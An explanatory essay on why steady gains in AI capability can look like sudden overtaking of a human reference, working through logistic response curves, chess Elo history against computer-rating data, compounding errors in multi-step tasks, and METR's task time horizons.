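# Why steady gains in AI capability can look like no change against a human reference and then flip suddenly

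## The pattern, and the terms needed to describe it

A machine can improve steadily for decades while losing to people almost every time, then overtake them within a few years. *Horses* describes this pattern with the refrain "Progress in engines was steady. Equivalence to horses was sudden." Andy Jones, one of the first researchers at the AI company Anthropic, gave it as a five-minute talk in the summer of 2025 and published the text that December.

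Jones describes three cases. Steam engines improved slowly for two centuries, and then most American horses disappeared within about twenty years. Chess programs improved at a steady rate for forty years, and within ten of those years a human grandmaster went from winning nine games in ten against them to losing nine in ten. Over about six months, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, took over most of the technical questions that new colleagues used to bring to Jones.

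The talk presents these cases without a mechanism, but much of the mechanism is arithmetic and can be described with a few terms. Suppose a program plays the same grandmaster year after year. Its *underlying skill* is whatever improves gradually as the program gets better, which people infer from results because they don't observe it directly. The grandmaster is the *fixed reference*, which stays the same while the program changes. A test, a human score or a cost level can also serve as the reference. The *response curve* is the function that turns skill into an observed result, here the share of games won, ignoring draws. *Parity* is the point at which the program and the grandmaster are equally likely to win.

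The *crossing* is the stretch in which the program's win rate rises from 10% to 90%. These limits are an established convention. Grubler (1997), in *Time for a Change*, used the same limits to measure how long new technologies took to spread, and got thirty-one years for the American canal network.

### The curve

The standard choice of response curve for a contest is the logistic function. Write *s* for the program's skill, *r* for the grandmaster's skill on the same scale, and *p* for the program's chance of winning:

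p = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − r))

Here e is the constant 2.718…, and the chance of winning, p, depends only on the gap between the two skills. The odds of winning are p / (1 − p), the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Under this formula they equal e^(s − r), so their natural logarithm, the *log-odds*, is s − r. The curve therefore assumes only that each extra unit of skill multiplies the odds by the same factor, about 2.7.

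| Skill gap (s − r) | Odds of winning | Chance of winning | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 to 55 | 2% | |
| −2 | 1 to 7.4 | 12% | 10 points |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 38 points |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 38 points |
| 4 | 55 to 1 | 98% | 10 points |

Each row is two units of skill above the last, but the gains in win rate are very unequal, and they shrink further outside the table. Going from a gap of −6 to a gap of −4 adds about 1.5 percentage points. The odds of winning improve more than sevenfold, but someone who watched twenty games before the change and twenty after would most likely see forty losses.

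Suppose the program starts twenty units behind and gains one unit a year (the numbers are made up). For the first fifteen years it wins fewer than one game in a hundred. It takes almost three more years to reach 10%, and the crossing then takes 4.4 years. The first year of progress adds less than a millionth of a percentage point to the win rate, while the same amount of progress in the year centred on parity adds 24 points.

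The same formula has an older use that is easy to confuse with this one. *The origins and development of the logit model* (Cramer, 2003) recounts how the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst devised the logistic function in the 1830s and 1840s to describe population growth over time. In Verhulst's model, growth is proportional to both the current population and the remaining room, so it starts slowly, speeds up, and then slows as the room runs out. A century later, the statistician Joseph Berkson advocated using the function as a response curve in tests of drugs and poisons. In such a test, the horizontal axis might show the dose of an insecticide and the vertical axis the chance that an insect dies. Berkson also coined "logit", another word for log-odds.

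Jones's chess case is like the insecticide example. Canals and mobile telephones spread along an S-curve over time partly because adopters bring in more adopters, whereas a chess program's wins don't lead to more wins. But if skill rises linearly over time, a plot of win rate by year follows exactly Verhulst's curve, so nobody can tell from the graph which mechanism produced it.

AI researchers use the response-curve version for test scores too. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) on one scale by assuming that a model's score is the logistic function of

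slope × (capability − difficulty)

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope corresponds to the *steepness* of the response curve, meaning how much the result changes for a given gain in skill near parity. The curve is steeper when the questions vary less in difficulty. Far below parity, the curve is flat. Ho and colleagues give the example of the early language models GPT and GPT-2, which would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable.

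They also point out that the zero and the unit of their scale are arbitrary. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The invented chess program's "one unit a year" is arbitrary in the same way, and is meaningful only together with the curve that converts units into wins.

### Four claims in one

"Steady progress, sudden equivalence" sounds like a single observation. It bundles together at least four:

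1. The response curve is S-shaped.
2. The underlying skill rises steadily.
3. Observers misread the flat part of the curve as a wide margin.
4. Consequences follow once the system passes parity.

Any of these can be true while the others are false, and the evidence for them is of quite different kinds.

The S-shape is the safest of them. A win rate cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so it has to flatten at both ends if skill ranges widely enough. Many other results have no such bounds nearby. A sprinter's time over 100 metres falls a little with each gain in speed, so anyone with a stopwatch can see the sprinter getting closer to the champion, even in years when the sprinter loses every race between them. The S-shape describes how win rate changes with skill, however quickly or slowly skill grows. A program that made no progress for a decade and then gained six units in a month would have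 the same response curve as one that improved gradually.

The claim that AI capability has risen steadily is a historical one, and it could be false even if the rest of the pattern holds. Ho and colleagues support it. They found that the best models' capability rose by about 0.55 of their units a year, along a roughly straight line, even though their method uses no information about dates. A newer finding counts against it. It comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which studied how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the finding: capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the rate has doubled, AI may suddenly overtake a human reference as much because of acceleration as because of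 the shape of any curve.

An observer misreads the pattern by looking at win rates or test scores and treating "still loses nearly always" as "still far behind". An observer who tracks log-odds, or any other measure that keeps moving during the losing years, need not make this mistake. It is hard to tell whether recent changes of mind about AI come from correcting it. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Patel (2026) describes moving within months from expecting superintelligence in "at least the better part of a decade" to expecting it by 2030. Perhaps Patel had been looking at the flat part of a curve. But one of the reasons Patel gives is evidence that AI already speeds up AI research. This changed Patel's view of the *rate* of progress, and someone who understood response curves perfectly might have needed to make the same change.

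Jones's horse example matters most for the claim about consequences, which is the claim that arithmetic supports least. According to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, AI now writes close to 100% of the code at many companies. Those companies ship software moderately faster and still need their engineers, although people had expected that much automation to make engineers obsolete and greatly increase output. Consequences can also come before AI matches experts. A system that gets a third of its answers right is well short of parity with an expert, but it may still be worth using if it is cheap and a person can check its answers quickly.

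The research group AI Impacts discussed an older version of this argument in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks.) In that version, because humans do the work now, going from slightly worse than humans to slightly better could bring a step change in value, even if that level of ability has no special significance in nature. AI Impacts judged the argument weak for two reasons. Humans differ in skill, so "competing with humans" does not refer to a single level of ability. The gap between person and machine also varies from task to task, which makes the change in value more gradual unless someone has to choose either a person or a machine for the whole job.

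AI Impacts also objected to payoff thresholds in general, such as the point at which a boat becomes just good enough to reach the next island. If people can see a large payoff ahead, they will put in more effort until the cost offsets much of the gain. The boat then arrives sooner but at greater expense, so value for money jumps less. The group said this reasoning was theoretical and that it did not know how well the evidence supported it.

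These are good objections to the claim about consequences, but they don't affect the S-shape, because a win rate against one grandmaster by definition involves only one opponent and one task. Jones's pattern also doesn't require a discontinuity in the group's sense, which is an advance well above what past progress would lead one to expect. The hypothetical chess program shows the pattern without ever departing from its trend.

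### Two kinds of threshold

At a gap of −0.1 the program wins 47.5% of its games, and at +0.1 it wins 52.5%. The two versions are almost the same, and nothing special happens inside the program between them. Parity is a threshold in the measurement, so its timing depends on the human chosen for comparison. If the reference were a club player instead of a grandmaster, the same program would have reached parity years earlier.

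Some thresholds are in the process itself. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of a nuclear chain reaction. Neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons, and the multiplication factor *k* is the number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. While *k* is below one, a single stray neutron leads to a total of 1 / (1 − *k*) neutrons, counting itself, which is ten at *k* = 0.9 and a hundred at *k* = 0.99. At one and above, the total has no limit, and the reaction keeps itself going until something lowers *k*. This happens even though *k* passes smoothly through one and the physics of each collision is the same on both sides. Unlike parity with a grandmaster, this threshold would stay in the same place if we changed the detector.

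People can predict a threshold in a process before reaching it, as Enrico Fermi's team did with the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. According to Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the team measured neutron activity as the pile of uranium and graphite grew. Activity heads towards infinity near the critical size, which makes it awkward to extrapolate, so they plotted a quantity with the activity in its denominator. That quantity fell towards zero as they added layers, and they extended the line to the axis to predict which layer would make the pile critical. The crossing was also slow. The finished pile had a multiplication factor k of about 1.0006 with all the absorbers out, and with a control rod one centimetre past the critical position, the intensity took about four hours to double.

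The two kinds are harder to tell apart in AI systems. Researchers have argued about this since 2022 in the debate over "emergent abilities", which are skills that smaller language models lack and that appear abruptly in larger ones. The obvious test is to change the measure and see whether the jump remains. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Schaeffer and colleagues did this in 2023 by replacing all-or-nothing scoring with smoother measures, such as the probability a model gives to each correct piece of text. They found steady improvement where there had been a jump, so in those cases the threshold was in the measurement.

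Smooth measures do not always remove the abrupt changes. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) followed language models through training and found abrupt swings in behaviour even when measuring the probability of correct answers minus the probability of incorrect ones. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models repeatedly from different random starting points. On some tasks the runs fell into two groups, one that had the skill and one that lacked it, and sharp breakthroughs appeared even under continuous measures. The share of runs in each group changed gradually with model size. The split itself could appear abruptly, but at a much smaller size than the one at which most runs succeeded. So there may be a real threshold in the process, but at a different point from the jump in scores.

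The process threshold that people discuss most for AI is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company has not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable. AI Impacts was sceptical of the general idea in 2018, arguing that feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough and far enough to dominate everything else. If such a loop did take hold, the assumption that skill grows steadily would no longer be safe. The crossing would still be 4.4 units wide on the logistic scale, but the system would get through those units faster than its past rate of progress implied.

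## Win rates against a fixed opponent, with chess as the worked case

A chess player plays better in some games than in others, so the weaker of two players sometimes finds the better moves and wins. This variation is enough to make the win rate against a fixed opponent an S-shaped function of the player's skill.

### Where the curve comes from

The idea comes from psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no natural unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. An observer who compares the same two specimens many times will not always prefer the same one. Thurstone proposed that the impression a specimen makes varies from one occasion to the next, and that the observer prefers whichever makes the stronger impression at the time. The same model describes a contest if players replace specimens and their performances replace impressions.

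In the simplest version, each side's performance varies around its skill along a normal (bell-shaped) curve, independently of the other side's and with the same standard deviation σ. The difference between the two performances then has a standard deviation of σ√2. With *s* and *r* as before, the program's chance of winning is

p = Φ((s − r) / (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A program far behind the grandmaster wins only when an exceptionally good game of its own meets a bad one of the grandmaster's, and a small gain in skill adds very few of those. Near parity, many games are close enough for the same gain to tip them. Φ is 10% at −1.28 and 90% at +1.28, so the crossing is 2 × 1.28 × √2, or about 3.6, times σ.

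Nothing outside the comparisons sets the size of σ, so Thurstone used σ as the unit of the scale. He called the scale "at best an artificial construct".

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a simpler formula. Each competitor *i* has a positive strength *w*, and the chance that *i* beats *j* is

wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

A player of strength 3 therefore beats a player of strength 1 in three games out of four. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, says the formula apparently first appeared in Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on chess competitions. If we write each strength as e raised to the power of a skill, the formula becomes the logistic curve. *Rating of players by Laplace approximation and dynamic modeling* (2023) notes that it also follows from Thurstone's model if performances follow an extreme-value distribution, which resembles a bell curve but is lopsided. *The many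 routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) covers other derivations, including one in which the formula is the simplest possible model under plausible constraints.

Arpad Elo's chess ratings, which date from the late 1950s, started from the normal curve. The formula in use today is Bradley and Terry's in different units:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

The difference is the player's Elo rating minus the opponent's, and the score counts a win as one point and a draw as half. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, 200 points gives 76%, and 400 points gives odds of ten to one. One unit of log-odds is about 174 points. Chess federations estimate the ratings from results. Players who score more than the formula predicts gain points, and players who score less lose them. The same formula is now also used outside chess. *ArtifactArena* (2026), for instance,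 uses it to rank artifacts made by AI models that play against each other.

The normal and logistic curves give almost the same width for the crossing. The normal version that the US Chess Federation first used gave a player 200 points ahead an expected score of 75%, which makes the crossing 760 points wide, compared with 763 on the logistic version. The curves do differ far from parity. A player 800 points behind has an expected score of 1.0% on the logistic curve and about 0.35% on the normal one, so early gains are even harder to see if the normal curve is the right one.

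### Luck, long matches and draws

The width of the crossing is proportional to σ, so the amount of luck in a game determines how abrupt an overtaking looks. Chess has little luck of the ordinary sort. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, points out that players see all the relevant information, with no hidden cards as in poker and no chance as in backgammon. Most of the variation comes from how well the two sides play.

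Suppose a skill gap gives the stronger side 90% of the games. If we added dice that doubled the spread of performances but left the skills alone, that share would drop to 74%. A program whose skill improved at the same rate would take twice as long to go from winning 10% of its games to winning 90%. Its Elo rating would rise half as fast, so a program that gained 50 points a year at chess would gain about 25 at chess with dice. The climb from 10% to 90% would still be 763 points, because the Elo formula defines points by the odds of winning.

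Regan found a related effect inside single games. A chess program gives each position a value, roughly in pawns, showing which side is ahead and by how much. Regan plotted these values against the points human players went on to score from those positions, and the results fitted a logistic curve almost perfectly. The curve was about 60% steeper for players rated in the 2600s than for players in the 1600s. Strong players waste fewer advantages, so the same advantage earns them more points on average.

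Long matches make the change more abrupt, because luck averages out. If there are no draws, a program that wins 60% of its games wins a 21-game match about 83% of the time. A program's chance of winning such a match rises from 10% to 90% with a gain of a little under 200 rating points, about a quarter of the gain needed for the same rise in a single game. People who hear only who won the match will therefore see a much more sudden reversal than those who follow the game scores.

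Chess games can end in draws, but Thurstone's model and the Bradley-Terry model both require a winner in every comparison. Other statisticians extended them to ties around 1970; *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023) cites Rao and Kupper's version and Davidson's. The Elo system counts a draw as half a point, so an expected score of 50% can mean that the two sides win equally often or that they draw every game.

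When draws are common, a program stops losing well before it starts winning, which matters for any claim about *winning* nine games in ten. If a grandmaster wins 90 games in 100 and loses the other ten, the score is 90% and the rating gap is 382 points. If the other ten are all draws, the score is 95% and the gap is 512 points. To reverse the result and win 90 games itself, the program must gain 763 points in the first case and 1,023 in the second.

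### Fifty points a year

Take a program that starts 800 points behind a grandmaster and gains 50 points a year, while the grandmaster's rating stays where it is.

| Year | Rating gap | Expected score | Gain over the following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −800 | 1.0% | 0.3 points |
| 4 | −600 | 3.1% | 1.0 points |
| 8 | −400 | 9.1% | 2.7 points |
| 12 | −200 | 24.0% | 5.6 points |
| 16 | 0 | 50.0% | 7.1 points |
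| 20 | +200 | 76.0% | 4.9 points |
| 24 | +400 | 90.9% | 2.1 points |

(The gains are in percentage points.) The first year of progress lifts the expected score from 1.0% to 1.3%, which is about three extra points in a thousand games. The year after parity lifts it from 50% to 57%. The time the crossing takes depends only on the speed at which the gap changes:

crossing time = 800 × log₁₀(9) / v ≈ 763 / v

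Here *v* is the program's yearly gain in Elo points minus the opponent's. The 9 is the odds at the upper limit of 90%, so a crossing from 5% to 95% would use 19 instead. The crossing from 10% to 90% takes about 15 years at 50 points a year and about 25 years at 30.

Whether 50 points a year counts as "steady" depends on the scale. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a post on the blog of the university's technology-policy centre, illustrates this with an invented rating called ExpElo, the exponential of the Elo rating. Both scales give the same predictions and the same crossing time, but a straight line in Elo becomes exponential growth in ExpElo. Bradley and Terry's strengths are a scale of this kind, and 50 Elo points multiply a program's strength by 1.33. The post's reason for preferring Elo is that chess officials had adopted it, with skill classes at even intervals of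 200 points, long before anyone was arguing about AI. That is a decent reason to use Elo, but the choice is still a convention.

### Jones's decade

According to Jones, chess programs improved steadily by 50 Elo points a year, and in the ten years from 2000 grandmasters went from winning 90% of their games against them to losing 90%.

These numbers don't fit together. A grandmaster who scores 90% is 382 points ahead. If the engine gained 50 points a year for ten years, the grandmaster would be 118 points behind but would still score 34%. For the grandmaster's score to fall to 10% in ten years, the engine would have to gain about 76 points a year, or about 102 if "win" and "lose" are meant literally and the remaining games are draws.

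Readers can check the dates against the rating list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, or SSDF. The association played programs against one another on standard hardware and published the results from 1984 until the end of 2023. At the end of 2000, the leading program was rated 2607. According to Regan, the grandmaster title requires a rating of 2500, and the highest rating any human had reached by the time of writing was Magnus Carlsen's 2882. A player would have needed a rating of about 2990 to score 90% against the leading program of 2000. A grandmaster rated 2500 could have expected to score about 35%.

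The figures for the end of the decade are much more reliable than those for the start. The top engine at the end of 2010 was rated 3227. A 2500 player would expect to score less than 2% against it, and a 2845 player 10%.

The list therefore puts the grandmaster's years of high scores earlier than Jones does. A 2500 player would have scored 90% against the list's leader in around 1990 and 10% in 2006. That 16-year gap is close to what the formula gives for 50 points a year. A 2800 player, about the level of a world champion, would have scored 90% against the leader of 1997 and below 10% against the leader of 2008. That drop took only eleven years, so "within ten years" is nearly right for a champion playing an ordinary desktop computer.

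The SSDF had anchored its ratings to human play using 337 tournament games between Swedish players and computers from 1987 to 1991. Sonas (2003) recounts in *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise* that the SSDF cut every rating by 100 points in August 2000 because the best programs were doing worse against humans than their ratings implied. An error of this type shifts the dates of the crossing by two years for every 100 points, at the usual rate of improvement, but doesn't change how long the crossing takes. For an ordinary grandmaster to have still scored 90% in 2000, the list would need to have been almost 500 points too high even after the cut.

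An error in the *spacing* of the ratings would be more serious, and Sonas, a chess statistician, thought there was one. A program that searches 17 moves ahead finds everything that a program searching 15 moves ahead finds. Humans don't look nearly that far ahead, so the extra depth counts for less against them. Programmers could also test new software against older programs and find weaknesses in their stored openings, which helps less against people. Sonas estimated that in games between computers, better hardware was adding 40 points a year and better software another 30; the gain against humans was much smaller.

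### How smooth the ratings were

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020) looked for sudden jumps in the SSDF list between 1984 and 2018, measuring each in years of progress at the previous rate. It found one jump worth four years, in 2008, and none worth ten or more, and said progress was otherwise very regular.

Over the long run that is fair. The top rating rose by 1,942 points between 1984 and 2020, or 54 a year. A different list gives much the same pace. In *Progress over the last 18 years*, a 2024 discussion on a computer-chess forum, Graham Banks of the rating group CCRL puts the difference between the programs Spike 1.1 and Stockfish 17 at 950 points. That is about 53 a year if the gap covers the 18 years in the title.

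Gains in individual years were less regular. The leader's rating rose by 196 points in 1985, fell by 11 in 1991, and rose by only 17 across 2004 and 2005. It then rose by 303 points in 2008 and by a total of three over the next five years.

Part of the 2008 leap comes from how the SSDF ran its tests. The leading programs had played on the same 1200 MHz processor since 2001, so several years of hardware progress reached the list at once when the association switched to a faster machine. The average program gained 120 points at that time. But a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead that year, and it also produced large jumps on lists that had not changed their hardware. AI Impacts attributes the leap partly to hardware and partly to software.

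The leap accounts for the last part of the champion's eleven-year crossing. A 2800 player could still expect to score 31% against the leader of 2007, but only 7% against the leader of 2008. That drop came from a jump in the ratings themselves, so it is a poor example of steady progress passing through a steep part of a curve.

Ratings also have a ceiling, partly because of draws. Regan argues that if a strong program can draw some share of its games against every opponent, no opponent can be rated more than a certain distance above it. If it draws a fifth of its games, it scores at least 10%, so an opponent can be rated at most 382 points higher. Princeton CITP cites research by Regan suggesting that perfect play would be rated about 3600, and it predicted in 2018 that progress would level off within a few years. The SSDF leader's rating rose from 3573 in 2020 to 3586 in 2023. The programs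 had passed every human long before this flattening, so it did not affect the crossing.

### What happened when people played

Regan's table of major events allows a direct check, though the notable human-computer games under standard tournament conditions number only in the low hundreds over about forty years.

| Year | Program | Opponent | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Deep Thought | Garry Kasparov | 0 out of 2 |
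| 1996 | Deep Blue | Kasparov | 2 out of 6 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | Kasparov | 3.5 out of 6 |
| 2000 | Deep Junior | Field at Dortmund | 4.5 out of 9 |
| 2002 | Deep Fritz | Vladimir Kramnik | 4 out of 8 |
| 2003 | Deep Junior | Kasparov | 3 out of 6 |
| 2003 | Fritz X3D | Kasparov | 2 out of 4 |
| 2004 | Three programs | Human team at Bilbao | 8.5 out of 12 |
| 2005 | Hydra | Michael Adams | 5.5 out of 6 |
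| 2006 | Deep Fritz | Kramnik | 4 out of 6 |

In 2000, Deep Junior scored exactly half the available points against the elite field at Dortmund, which is hard to reconcile with a grandmaster winning nine games in ten against computers. Deep Blue had already beaten the world champion, Kasparov, three years earlier, though only by one point over six games. Lyman (2008), in *Humans Are No Match For Computers In Chess World*, recalls that the public took this match as settling whether computers were better than humans at chess. Top players did not, because they thought Kasparov had inexplicably collapsed in the last game. Lyman says Kramnik's loss to a computer in 2006 settled the question.

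Regan also used a later chess program to rate both sides by the quality of their moves. It rated Deep Blue's play in 1997 at 2850, give or take 190, and Kasparov's at 2585, give or take 260. Because these ranges overlap, unlike those for Hydra and Adams in 2005, they give the sceptical players some support.

Jones's 90% fits the early 1990s much better. In *Man vs Machine*, Sonas (2003) estimated that top grandmasters had been roughly 300 rating points ahead of top computers a decade earlier, enough to win a 100-game match by about 85 to 15.

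Two older matches fit steady progress surprisingly well. In 1968 David Levy, an international master rated 2380 in 1971, bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. In 1978 he scored 4.5 out of 6 against the program Chess 4.7, which corresponds to a lead of about 190 rating points. If programs had then gained 50 points a year, he would have been about 360 points behind by 1989, with an expected score of 11%. That year he lost 4–0 to Deep Thought. Ten games are too few to estimate the rate of progress precisely, and Levy may not have been playing as well by 1989.

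The matches from 1997 to 2003 are a poor fit for a steady gain of 50 rating points a year. If programs had drawn level with the best players in 1997 and then improved at that rate relative to them, they should have been scoring about 85% by 2003, but they were scoring 50%. Some of the shortfall is due to a change of machine, because IBM retired Deep Blue, which had special-purpose chips, and the later programs ran on hardware that anyone could buy. That cannot be the whole explanation, since Sonas found that the later programs weren't gaining on the best players either. Seven events in a row against players rated above 2700 had ended in a tie.

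In *Are chess computers improving faster than grandmasters?* (2003), Sonas examined 742 games played between leading programs and humans over fifteen years. The programs' results against people improved by about 30 points a year. But their recent gains all came from beating opponents rated below 2550 more heavily. Against stronger opponents, they were doing no better than three years before. Sonas's explanation was that the best humans were improving just as fast, partly by learning how to play against computers. If so, the reference was not fixed, and *v* in the crossing formula was close to zero for several years even though the programs kept getting better.

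Sonas's *Computers vs computers and humans* (2003) also suggests that computers' scores against people rose less steeply with rating advantage than Elo's formula predicts. Sonas reported that the strongest programs scored less than predicted against humans rated more than 100 points below them, and more than predicted against humans rated above 2600. Sonas presented this as research in progress. If the finding holds, a program must gain more than the 763 points implied by Elo's formula to go from scoring 10% against people to scoring 90%.

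Sonas concluded from the standstill that computers would not inevitably pull ahead and that the two sides might still be deadlocked in ten years. The following year, the human team at Bilbao lost 8.5 to 3.5, which ChessBase (2004), a chess news site, called a disaster for the grandmasters. The year after that, Adams managed only one draw in six games. Sonas had wrongly assumed that a pause in relative progress would last. The flat part of the S-curve does not explain this error, because programs and champions were level, at the steepest part of the curve, where progress should be easiest to see.

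Experts had also disagreed about the trend earlier. In 1990 the programmer Hans Berliner and colleagues concluded from experiments that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not reach world championship level "in any foreseeable time". That year Deep Thought's designers projected that deeper search would take their machine to a rating of 3400. According to Regan, later progress fell between the two projections.

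Jones is right that decades of fairly regular improvement took chess programs from nearly always losing to nearly always winning, and that most of the change in results came within a limited part of that time. For an ordinary grandmaster, that part began around 1990 and lasted about 16 years. It lasted ten years only for a champion facing a desktop computer, and only if the 2008 jump is included. Even then, match results against the best players rose, stalled for about five years and rose again, which would not happen if programs improved smoothly against a fixed opponent.

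## Tasks that count only if every step is right

A chess player who blunders can still win if the opponent blunders later, but in many tasks a single mistake is enough to fail. One wrong digit makes a sum wrong, and one faulty line can stop a computer program from running. Under *all-or-nothing scoring*, which gives credit only when the whole answer or task is right, a small improvement at each step can raise the chance of success from near zero to near certainty.

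### A hundred steps in a row

Suppose a task has *n* steps, and a system gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the task is then p^n.

| Chance of getting one step right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

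If a good system got slightly better at individual steps, someone who marked only finished hundred-step tasks would see it go from useless to reliable.

How much steeper the chain makes the curve depends on how we measure skill. To take the success rate from 10% to 90%, *p* has to rise by 80 percentage points for a single step, but only from 97.7% to 99.9% for a hundred-step task. That smaller rise is still hard to achieve, because the system must make about 22 times fewer errors per step. If we measure skill as the log-odds of getting a step right, the range over which success rises from 10% to 90% narrows from 4.4 units for one step to 3.1 for a hundred, and adding more steps barely narrows it further. On that scale, a longer chain mostly moves the range to a higher level of skill.

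The approach to the crossing changes more. On the ordinary logistic curve, raising the success rate from 1% to 10% takes 2.4 units of skill. For the hundred-step task it takes 0.7, so the first few successes give less than a third as much warning. Going from 90% to 99% takes about 2.4 units in both cases.

### Retries and shared causes of failure

A system that notices a failed step can try it again. If each attempt independently succeeds 90% of the time, a second attempt cuts the failure rate per step from one in ten to one in a hundred, and a third cuts it to one in a thousand. The chance of finishing a hundred steps rises from 0.003% to 37% and then to 90%, even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed than before.

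Retries also make the crossing steeper. With two attempts, a step fails only if both attempts fail, so halving the error rate of a single attempt cuts the step's failure rate to a quarter. For a hundred-step task, allowing one retry per step narrows the crossing from 3.1 units of log-odds to 1.7.

Retrying helps only if the system notices its failures. If it notices nine in ten, unlimited retries still leave about 1.1% of its steps wrong, and it finishes 33% of hundred-step tasks. Past a certain point, getting better at spotting errors helps the system more than making fewer of them.

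Failures also tend to occur together. A system that misunderstands the instructions may do badly throughout, while one that understands them may get nearly everything right. Suppose a system gets 99.9% of steps right on half of its tasks and 90% on the other half. Its average is about 95%, and using that average in p^n gives a success rate of 0.6% on hundred-step tasks. The actual rate would be about 45%. In the extreme case, where all steps succeed or fail together, a hundred-step task is no harder than a single step and the curve is no steeper. Retries also help less when failures share a cause, since a system that makes the same mistake every time gains nothing from another attempt.

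### Half-lives and time horizons

Nobody can easily count the steps in a realistic task, such as fixing a fault in a large program. Researchers who study AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps on their own, therefore often use the time a person would need. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute of that human time, much as radioactive atoms decay at a constant rate. An agent's chance of completing a task of *t* minutes is then

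2^(−t/h)

where *h* is the agent's half-life, the length of task that it completes half the time. This is p^n with one minute as the step. An agent that gets through 99% of minutes without a fatal mistake has a half-life of 69 minutes. At 99.9%, the half-life is about eleven and a half hours.

The model fits only one number, the agent's half-life, and uses it to predict the success rate at any task length. An agent should complete 80% of tasks a third as long as its half-life, and 99% of tasks one-seventieth as long. An agent with a half-life of twelve hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about ten minutes.

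Under the model, each doubling of the half-life replaces the success rate on a fixed task with its square root. If an agent completes a task once in 10,000 attempts, successive doublings raise its success rate to 1%, 10%, 32%, 56%, 75%, 87% and 93%.

METR uses a different curve. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers estimate how long a human expert takes over each task, and then fit a logistic curve for each agent that predicts success from that time. The curve uses the logarithm of the time, so it can be written as

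chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *h* is the agent's *time horizon*, the task length at which the fitted curve passes through 50%, and β sets its steepness. The log-odds of success are β × (log *h* − log *t*). This has the same form as the chess formula, with log *h* as the program's skill and log *t* as the grandmaster's.

With β = 1, the two curves are close for tasks shorter than the horizon and far apart for longer ones. For a task ten times as long as the horizon, the half-life model gives a 0.1% chance of success and the logistic curve gives 9%. Both curves can still describe the same agent, because if the failure rate per minute is exponentially distributed across tasks, the average of the half-life curves is exactly the logistic curve with β = 1. A logistic fit to a mixed set of tasks therefore doesn't rule out a constant failure rate within each task.

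Stronger evidence against a universal failure rate per minute comes from *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026). Fithian refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems was nearly flat for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, and close to a straight line elsewhere. If every minute carried the same risk of failure, 30-minute tasks would be clearly harder than 3-minute ones. Human time may be a poor measure of the number of steps in that range. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was also much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so equal multiples of time need not be equal gains in skill.

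### The size of the horizons

In its January update, METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time of the best models' horizons at 196 days. For a task of fixed length, the half-life model then implies that the crossing from 10% to 90% success takes about 2.4 years. The preceding rise from 1% to 10% takes one doubling, or about six and a half months. Under the logistic curve with β = 1, the crossing takes 3.4 years and the rise from 1% to 10% takes 1.9 years. The amount of warning therefore differs greatly between the two curves, even though they place the 50% point at almost the same time.

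Data on long tasks could settle the choice, but they are sparse. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gave the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model's predecessor, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the interval was wide because the model had nearly exhausted the test. When a model passes most of the tasks, its 50% point depends on the few longest ones or lies beyond them. The problem remained in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

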